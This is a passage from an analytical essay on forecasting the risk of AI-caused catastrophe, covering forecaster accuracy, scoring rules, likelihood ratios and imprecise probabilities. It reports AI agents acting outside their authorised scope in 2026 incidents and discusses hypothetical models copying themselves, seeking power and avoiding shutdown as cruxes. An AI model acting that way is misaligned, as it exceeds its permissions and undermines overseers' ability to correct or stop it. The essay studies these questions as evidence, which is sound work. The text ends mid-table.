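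Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

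The AI results count somewhat against the superforecasters, but less than four separate misses would, because all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in AI systems. They also concern how fast AI improves, which is only part of the question about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 3.8% chance of causing extinction if it did. If she raised the 10% to 50%, her estimate would be 1.9%, still below the experts' median. If her estimate was low because she trusted people to keep control, she has little reason to change it after seeing the benchmark results.

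Judging the groups only by the surprising AI results would also be a mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that when people evaluate forecasters only on extreme events that happened, even the most skilful are bound to look bad. Someone who predicts a crash every year would do well on such a test because it ignores the false alarms. It is fair to assess the AI questions separately if they are chosen for their subject rather than for their dramatic results.

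These results don't support the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk. Across the participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. That is weak evidence either way, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which would hide a modest correlation.

The results do weaken one argument for preferring the lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, argued in an essay written before the results came out that anyone who gives weight to these forecasts should prefer the superforecasters', because domain experts had done worse in past research. In this tournament, the superforecasters did no better than the domain experts.

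More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. Under the log scoring rule, the superforecasters would score about 0.08 higher than the experts if he hasn't, and about 2.2 lower if he has.

### Can anyone detect an overestimate of a rare event?

Most of the evidence that people can forecast well comes from questions about events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) puts this range of probabilities at roughly 5% to 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is useless below this range, because a forecaster could overestimate the probability of rare events by orders of magnitude and nobody would be able to tell.

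Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but by one calculation, each would have to make around 100 million forecasts for there to be a 95% chance that F's log score is better. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion.

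G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. On events with a true probability below ε, his average loss is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Only a fraction ε of events are that rare, so his average loss over all events is of order ε² or ε³, respectively. Scores on individual questions have a variance of about 0.1, so detecting such a small difference takes around 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ forecasts under the log score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² under the Brier score.

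These figures assume that F and G forecast different sets of events, which Narayanan and Kapoor state but do not discuss. Most of the variation then comes from which questions each forecaster happens to get. If F gets more toss-ups, he will score worse than G for reasons unrelated to rare events. But if both answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, and those scores cancel exactly when the two are compared.

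The calculation for that case is the writer's own, not a published result. It uses the formulas that Serafini and colleagues give for the mean and variance of the difference between two forecasters' scores. The true probability of a rare event is taken to be p = εu, where u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

- **Log score.** F's average advantage on a rare question is about ε(u ln u + 1 − u), which averages ε/4 over all values of u. The variance of the difference is about εu(ln u)², which also averages ε/4.
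- **Brier score.** F's average advantage is (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3. The variance is about 4p(ε − p)², which averages ε³/3.

After n rare questions, F's average lead is n times his advantage on one question, while the standard deviation of that lead grows only with √n. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

n = (1.645 × standard deviation ÷ average advantage)².

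| Writer's arithmetic, with ε = 0.01 | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage on a rare question | 0.0025 | 0.000033 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.05 | 0.00058 |
| Rare questions needed | about 1,080 | about 810 |
| All questions needed, if 1 in 100 is rare | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

The answer is therefore roughly 100,000 questions under either score, instead of 100 million or a trillion. Only about 1,000 of them do any work, and an organiser who wanted to test for this fault could leave out the rest. (The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which is a rough fit here because only four or five of the rare events would happen. The result should be about the right size all the same.)

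A thousand questions is about six times the tournament's 172, and few of its participants would have agreed to answer that many. The events also have to be reasonably independent. The answers to a thousand questions about bank failures in the same year might all depend on whether there was a financial crisis. But a forecaster who answered ten questions a week would finish in about two years, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling the fault "simply empirically undetectable".

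Their worry is more justified for much smaller probabilities. By the rule of three, if a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high. Showing that a set of events has an average risk below one in a million would take about 3 million of them without a single occurrence. A track record could therefore show that a forecaster's 1% estimates are too high, but could hardly show whether an estimate of one in a million should have been one in 100,000. The main estimates of extinction from AI are mostly large enough to be tested on other events. By the same rule, testing a figure of 3% would take about 100 events, and testing 0.38% would take about 800.

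Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score leads people to inflate small risks. Because a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. But someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. The mean is still the right figure for calculating an expected loss.

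### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, and delayed payment can distort what people report. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) proves that payment schemes that normally reward honesty stop doing so if forecasters prefer money sooner and get paid when the event occurs. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen next year or in ten years, and a forecaster values a dollar paid in ten years half as much as a dollar paid next year. If her payment is based on the log score, she does best by reporting about a 67% chance that the event happens next year, instead of 50%. The paper also found strong evidence of such misreporting in a real tournament.

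Extinction is the extreme case for rewarding accurate forecasts, because a forecaster who correctly predicted it could never be paid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking an adviser for the chance that a firm will go bankrupt when only the firm can pay her. She can collect only if the firm survives, so she has an incentive to say zero whatever she believes.

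Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and come close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to look for the truth too.

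They tested this on questions that did have answers. People paid for predicting superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people paid for predicting the events themselves, and both groups beat a control group with no such incentive. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. However, Lehmann notes that the first study randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups, and that those who used the method predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters instead of each other's. They may have assumed that the panel knew better than they did, an assumption that experts may not make when predicting their equals.

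The main objection is that the method rewards agreement, whether or not the shared answer is true. Lehmann gives the example of two players who each label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write only "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

Karger and colleagues discuss how forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could agree without doing research. In their example, three people estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. They would all win if they all answered zero without doing any research, or if they all did the research and answered 500 million. The agreement on zero collapses if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the research and that research leads everyone to the same answer. The researchers also argue that large teams share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a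 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

For AI risk, this defence is not very convincing. The person who finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to shift the median, and the tournament's months of argument persuaded few people. Research on AI risk also doesn't lead everyone to the same answer. For example, if the organisers had scored the Olympiad question only by agreement among superforecasters, someone who correctly expected a gold-level result by July 2025 would have done best to guess something near her colleagues' 2.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's medians are now public, so future participants can start from those and barely adjust them.

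In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views tended to give lower risks of catastrophe and extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They may have understood the arguments better. But the correlation could appear even if the higher estimates were right, because most participants gave low estimates and people tend to assume that others think as they do. A participant with a low estimate could therefore score well by writing down her own view, while one with a high estimate had to realize that most others disagreed with her.

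Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend them yet. Many of the methods are so complicated that the people answering don't understand what earns them the reward.

### Getting people to state very small probabilities

Even honest forecasters may not be able to turn a faint suspicion into a number. The college graduates whose estimates fell almost a million-fold when they answered in odds were presumably honest in both formats. Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) notes that experts, practised forecasters and laypeople have often given positive probabilities to nearly impossible events. Its own forecasters could not enter zero for any range of values, so the entry form may cause part of the effect. The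 study recommends interviewing forecasters who do and don't give such probabilities to find out how they arrive at their numbers.

Payment seems to make forecasts of low-probability events more accurate. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment on such events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which some people earned more for coming close to a combination of other people's forecasts. They were more accurate than people who were simply asked for a forecast, and about as accurate as people paid by the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is also working on better methods for low-probability forecasts.

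Researchers can test question formats in the same way. They could ask some people for percentages and others for odds about events with known frequencies, such as a particular kind of accident, and see which answers come closer. If one format consistently gave better answers, that would be a reason to use it for AI too, though it might not be the best format for a danger with no frequency.

### From other rare events to this one

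A forecaster who has done very well on 1,000 questions about rare events may still be unreliable on a different kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much we should trust someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would hardly make the landing more believable, because forecasting elections is very different from forecasting the arrival of aliens.

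A track record on other subjects can help us judge an estimate of AI risk if it reveals a habitual error, since a forecaster probably carries such habits from one subject to another. If the events to which he gives a 1% chance happen only once in 10,000 times, his 1% for extinction from AI is probably too high as well. But a good record on coups and earthquakes comes largely from knowing how often they happen, and no one has such a frequency for superintelligence. If someone puts the risk at 3% because she expects machines to escape human control, her record on earthquakes would neither refute nor support that estimate.

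Questions about AI itself are closer to the subject of superintelligence risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that predicting AI milestones well is evidence that a forecaster will keep doing so. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to the forecasts of whoever does best. A US government-sponsored tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking forecasters this way can identify people who clearly outperform the rest. Sarma and colleagues still regard extending the method to long-range questions as an open problem.

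If a forecaster had predicted past AI milestones very accurately, her estimate of when very capable systems will arrive would deserve more weight. Her record would be much weaker evidence that she can judge whether people could control a system smarter than they are, because nobody has yet had to control one.

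## What evidence would change the estimates?

People whose estimates start far apart may still agree in the end if they see enough of the same evidence. How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off on 90% of evenings with a kitchen fire, and on 30% of evenings without one because the family often burns toast. The likelihood ratio is 3. To update, multiply it by the odds:

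odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

If the chance of a fire on any evening is 1 in 1,000, the alarm raises it to about 3 in 1,000.

Here, the hypothesis is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The table applies the rule to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament, and to two estimates from a later study, 0.12% from sceptical participants and 20% from worried participants.

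| Estimate before | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.36% | 20% |
| 0.38% | 1.1% | 44% |
| 20% | 43% | 98% |

Evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would raise the superforecasters' estimate by less than one percentage point and the highest estimate by 23 points. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, roughly the combined strength of five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3. The same evidence would move someone who began at 20% to 98%. If two people agree about every ratio, the factor between their odds never changes, and their percentages come close together only when the evidence is overwhelming in one direction.

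Ratios multiply like this only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Five newspapers that copy the same report of a fire count as one piece of evidence. Under the same rule, someone who would raise her estimate if AI systems misbehaved in a test has to lower it, at least slightly, if they behave well.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find the evidence that would change their minds. The institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024), calls this an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together on a method for settling their dispute.

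The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because of the growing political attention to AI, which had little to do with what the sceptics had told them. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to respond.

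The sceptics were familiar with the other side's case. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group, and had extra reading and sessions with experts on AI risk. In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's arguments much as the other group would have done. The result also fits the earlier tournament, where four months of discussion had moved neither side much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

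Scholars in other fields also often keep their views after adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants reported a change of belief and 24% reported none, while most of the rest said the answer was complicated.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that such disagreement cannot persist among ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from identical probabilities, once their estimates and rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice, and it did not hold for the participants in this study.

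### What would change their minds

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's estimate. They chose 33 to forecast in about ten minutes each, and four to forecast in about an hour each. The table gives the median answers for some events that might happen by 2030. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, and METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

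| Event | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.20% |
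| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The METR finding would multiply the sceptics' median estimate by ten but leave the concerned participants' median at 25%. A person who already expects something learns less when it happens. Some concerned participants even thought the finding would be mildly good news, because it would mean the tests had caught the behaviour.

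In both groups, the median participant would not change their estimate at all in response to several popular indicators, such as US economic growth averaging 4% a year to 2030 or a US government requirement to test AI systems before release. Participants disagreed about the effect of much faster growth. Ten thought that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Such growth might mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

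Rosenberg and colleagues score a question by how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. They call this the value of information, although it measures only changes in belief, and whether the answer is worth paying for is a separate matter. Their worked examples fit the standard measure of uncertainty from information theory, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

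H measures the uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. It is zero when the probability p is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. A question's value is the current H minus the average H after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Dividing this value by the current H gives the share of the uncertainty that the question removes on average. A question whose answer revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%.

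In one example, a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty. Each participant's most informative question removed a median of 5.3% of uncertainty in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

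A second measure is how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. The METR question scored highest. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, it would close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point. If METR found the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow. If METR did not find them by then, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink.

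Other questions would widen the gap on average. If the alignment researchers became less worried, so would the concerned group, but most sceptics would ignore the change because they did not trust those researchers' judgement. Of the questions that will be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is reasonable if those people would do so only for a good reason. But if every superforecaster is waiting for the others to change their minds first, good evidence may take a long time to have any effect.

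The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect any single question to change those estimates. To be consistent, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their probability. Someone at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, or at most a 0.5% chance of moving to 20%.

These results come from 22 people, and many of their answers took ten minutes. The organisers also didn't ask how participants would respond if several of the events happened together, so the study cannot show how much of the gap all the cruxes would explain combined.

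### The pace of change and long arguments

The groups agreed more than their estimates suggest, and differed mainly about when AI would cause a catastrophe. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

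| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate of the chance of these outcomes before 2100 is less than five times the sceptics', but its estimate for existential catastrophe is more than 150 times theirs. The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not count. The sceptics thought it would be especially hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. That does not explain the whole gap, because the groups also disagreed widely about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median estimate was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

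The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, even with very capable AI in it. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies take years to adopt new technology. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2450. The concerned group's was 2045. (A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether this would include people who choose to follow AI advisers that serve them well, so the participants may not all have had the same event in mind.)

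The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics began with the observation that history rarely changes course quickly, and the concerned participants began with the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The choice of comparison determines whether someone needs special reasons to expect human extinction or to expect survival. In the survey, sceptics wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while concerned participants wrote that survival would require many things to go right.

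The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to want demonstrations. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to supply a theory of why it will happen, so the difference might not be one of temperament. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to convince people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. He also thought the concerned had more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

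This dispute is partly about likelihood ratios. A persuasive argument is evidence for its conclusion only if people find such arguments more often for true conclusions than for false ones. If clever people can build an equally persuasive six-step case for almost any future, the ratio is close to 1 and the sceptics are right not to change their estimates. Researchers could study this by checking how many old multi-step predictions about technology came true. The institute has proposed a similar study to test whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than others. Until someone does this kind of research, neither group has much basis for its confidence about how much such arguments should change people's estimates.

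### The incidents of 2026

The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. In 2026 AI laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases on real systems. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.)

A worried reader will see this as the instrumental convergence that many safety researchers expect, a tendency for systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as gaining resources and getting around restrictions. The agents crossed a boundary even though nobody had given them a hostile aim. If developers cannot keep today's agents within their limits, the reader will doubt that they could control a system that outperforms them in nearly every field.

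A sceptical reader will see a new technology failing in ways that engineers can study and correct. People discovered the incidents and remained in control throughout. One sceptic in the 2023 study had argued in advance that even a positive METR finding might involve only weak versions of the abilities, need not lead to harm, and would probably prompt people to strengthen their safeguards. On this view, we should expect early accidents whether or not AI ends in catastrophe, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

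Some readers will also distrust evidence that comes from AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that while the cigarette makers of the 1950s defended themselves by asking for more research, AI companies flood the public debate with possible future risks. If companies would issue alarming predictions whether or not the danger was real, those predictions are weak evidence of danger. He was writing in April, before the summer's disclosures, and his argument applies less well to them. When a company reports that its own product went where it had no permission to go, it is describing a past event that outsiders can investigate, and it is exposing itself to lawsuits.

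The incidents are strong evidence about reliability, because they show that current agents don't always keep to their instructions. They are also evidence about oversight, since the agents crossed the boundary before anyone stopped them. The strength of that evidence depends on how many agents ran without trouble over the same period and how quickly people noticed the ones that didn't.

The incidents provide much less evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence, or whether a loss of control over one would be permanent. A chain like Carlsmith's makes it easier to see how evidence about one step affects the total. He gave 40% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to release. If he raised that to 60% because of the incidents and left the other steps unchanged, his total would go from about 5% to 7.7%. Someone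 who thought the same weakness also made the later steps more likely would raise the total further.

The fact that people regained control is only mildly reassuring, because they can only investigate incidents they recovered from. The same selection effect makes humanity's long survival weaker evidence that the risk is low.

One of the 2023 cruxes gives a rough check on both readings. It was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power, such as by hacking or getting around its developers' restrictions. The 2026 incidents resemble some of the listed behaviour, but the crux also requires an attempt to disable the system. If the event happened, the median sceptic expected to move from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 30%, which correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2 and 1.3. The participants'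 forecasts therefore suggest that evidence of this kind should raise both groups' estimates somewhat but leave them almost as far apart as before.

But the sceptics gave that event only a 5% chance by 2030, against 30% from the concerned group. If it happens, the sceptics will have less reason to trust their expectations about how AI systems behave, even if they still think extinction very unlikely. Several incidents in one year would not justify applying the ratio several times, since similar models with similar training probably share the same faults.

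### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove unnecessary, but one that waits for better evidence may act too late.

Suppose a government puts the risk at 20%. If it restricts AI now, there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe was coming. It might prefer to wait for a clear warning, such as an AI system that people manage to shut down only with great difficulty. Assume such a warning has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and no chance otherwise. In half the cases where the danger is real, the government will then wait for a warning that never comes. Several years without a warning would lower its estimate only to about 11%, because the absence of a warning is half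 as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is (a likelihood ratio of one half).

Governments can reduce the dilemma by choosing cheap, reversible measures, or by deciding in advance which findings would trigger stricter ones. The second approach works for dangers that emerge gradually, but it also requires people to agree on what the trigger means, which proved hard with the METR question. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant running spare copies on rented computers or breaking into secure private ones, which would be far more difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants' existing views influenced how they imagined such events. Someone who already feared AI would picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic would picture something that met the criteria only on a technicality.

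## Is a single probability the right way to state the uncertainty?

Two people may both put the risk from superintelligence at 5%, one after years of study and the other after a minute's thought. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell that the second person might change it to 50% tomorrow. Some researchers therefore want experts to state their uncertainty in another form. Many Bayesians reply that a single number is enough, and that anyone who has to act will end up relying on one.

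### Why one number might be enough

Suppose a ban on the most powerful AI systems would halve the risk of extinction, but would also delay new medicines, causing an expected 100 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would be expected to prevent more deaths than it causes if the risk is above 2.5%. A government that rejects the ban because it would cause too many deaths is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no minister would state a figure. Its decisions on other measures would further narrow the range of probabilities implied by its actions.

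People can also disagree without noticing when they state a risk in words instead of numbers. In Michie's poll, one person who called the risk "negligible" may have meant 1%, while another may have meant one in a million.

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that people who don't assign a single, precise probability to an event can miss out on free money. He imagines someone offering two bets, one right after the other, on an event such as rain tomorrow.

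| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone who assigns rain a single probability will want Bet A if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, so she will always want at least one of them. Someone who will say only that the chance is between 10% and 80% has no clear reason to take either. Bet A's expected return could be anything from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and Bet B's anything from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, when taking both would have earned her $5 for certain.

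But she makes this mistake only if she judges each bet on its own. If she looks ahead and compares complete plans, taking both bets guarantees $5 and no other plan guarantees a gain, so even a very cautious person would take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that Elga has since acknowledged that some rules for choosing with a range forbid refusing both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong. The example is still a useful warning for governments, which often consider one measure at a time.

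### Ranges of probabilities

Elga also describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend 54%, or any other exact figure, as the chance that the next object is toothpaste. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable.

Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person with imprecise probabilities to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion. If a coin has landed heads in about 50 of 100 tosses, every member will put the chance of heads close to 50%. If nobody knows anything about the coin, the members' figures may run from 0 to 100%. A single probability would be about 50% in both cases.

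Many people treat known and unknown odds differently. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A range of probabilities for blue, from 0 to two thirds, fits both if people dislike unknown odds. The choices don't show whether that dislike is reasonable, and some people may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

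A range can also follow from a specific gap in what an analyst knows. Suppose she assigns probabilities of 60% and 70% to two steps towards a catastrophe, but has no idea how the steps are related. The chance that both happen is between 30%, if they coincide as rarely as possible, and 60%, if the first never happens without the second. She could multiply the two probabilities and report 42%, but that would assume the steps are independent.

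The main difficulty is choosing the ends of the range. Someone who starts with 0 to 100% will still have that range after any ordinary evidence, because it always includes probabilities too close to 0 or 100% for the evidence to move them much. A narrower range changes with evidence, though it may become wider. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would turn a range of 0.12% to 20% into one of 0.36% to 43%.

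### How firmly someone holds a number

Forecasters could instead keep the single number and say how resilient it is, meaning how little new evidence would change it. By Laplace's rule, the probability of heads for an untested coin starts at 50% and rises to 67% after one head. For a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, the probability is also 50%, but another head raises it only to about 50.5%.

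The 2023 study of sceptical and worried participants collected information of this kind. For example, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if METR found that models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. A government that had this information as well as the estimate would know which test results to watch. But resilience doesn't change today's expected loss, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it can't justify preferring a bet on the well-tested coin.

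### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) goes further and recommends splitting an opinion into three parts. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, explains the idea with a six-sided die. A player has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

One of the six sides definitely has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Belief here is a technical term for the strength of the evidence in favour. Two sides definitely have no star, so at most four have one, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap, 3/6, represents the player's ignorance. If she had seen every side, both numbers would equal the ordinary probability.

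For AI, an expert would divide her opinion into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Lohn writes this as [C, N, I]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or everything except the evidence against. To turn the three numbers into a probability, he uses the rule

probability = C/(C + N).

The table applies this rule to three triplets from his brief, and compares it with splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes.

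| Opinion [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule | Probability with ignorance split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 100% | 62.5% |

Lohn uses the first two rows to show that two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things. The first thinks she knows everything relevant and that most of it points away from catastrophe, while the second thinks she knows almost nothing.

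The rule is hard to accept, because it leaves ignorance out of the calculation. It assumes that the missing evidence would favour catastrophe in the same proportion as the evidence the expert already has. That is a reasonable guess for the die if someone chose the visible sides at random. For the second expert, it means extending a pattern from 0.4% of the question to the other 99.6%. If she moved 0.001 from N to C, her probability of catastrophe would double to 50%.

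The third row is worse. An expert with some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance would have to call catastrophe certain. (Lohn does not apply the rule to this triplet, which he offers as an example of someone who says "probability" but means Belief.)

In a footnote, Lohn describes ignorance as effectively a starting probability of 0.5, which would suggest an even split. But an even split gives about 50% to any disaster that nobody has studied. The probability also depends on how the expert lists the outcomes. If she divides her ignorance equally among extinction, a permanent loss of control and neither, the probability of a catastrophe in the second row is about two thirds. The three numbers therefore don't determine a probability. Anyone who needs one has to judge what the missing evidence would show, and people disagree about that too.

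The choice of rule also affects Lohn's suggestion that worried and sceptical experts might have the same Belief in catastrophe. The opinions [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] both have a Belief of 0.0005, but his rule converts them to 25% and 0.1%, which is about the gap between the two groups in the 2023 study. Splitting the uncertainty evenly would give 50% and 25% instead. Lohn doesn't claim that the participants thought this way, and he infers from their arguments that they probably disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe as well.

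### Combining two experts

Lohn then imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and have no ignorance, so their opinions are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their matching certainties gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's certainty of catastrophe by the other's certainty of none. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two numbers by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

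| Rule | Combined opinion | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 0.042 | 0.042 |
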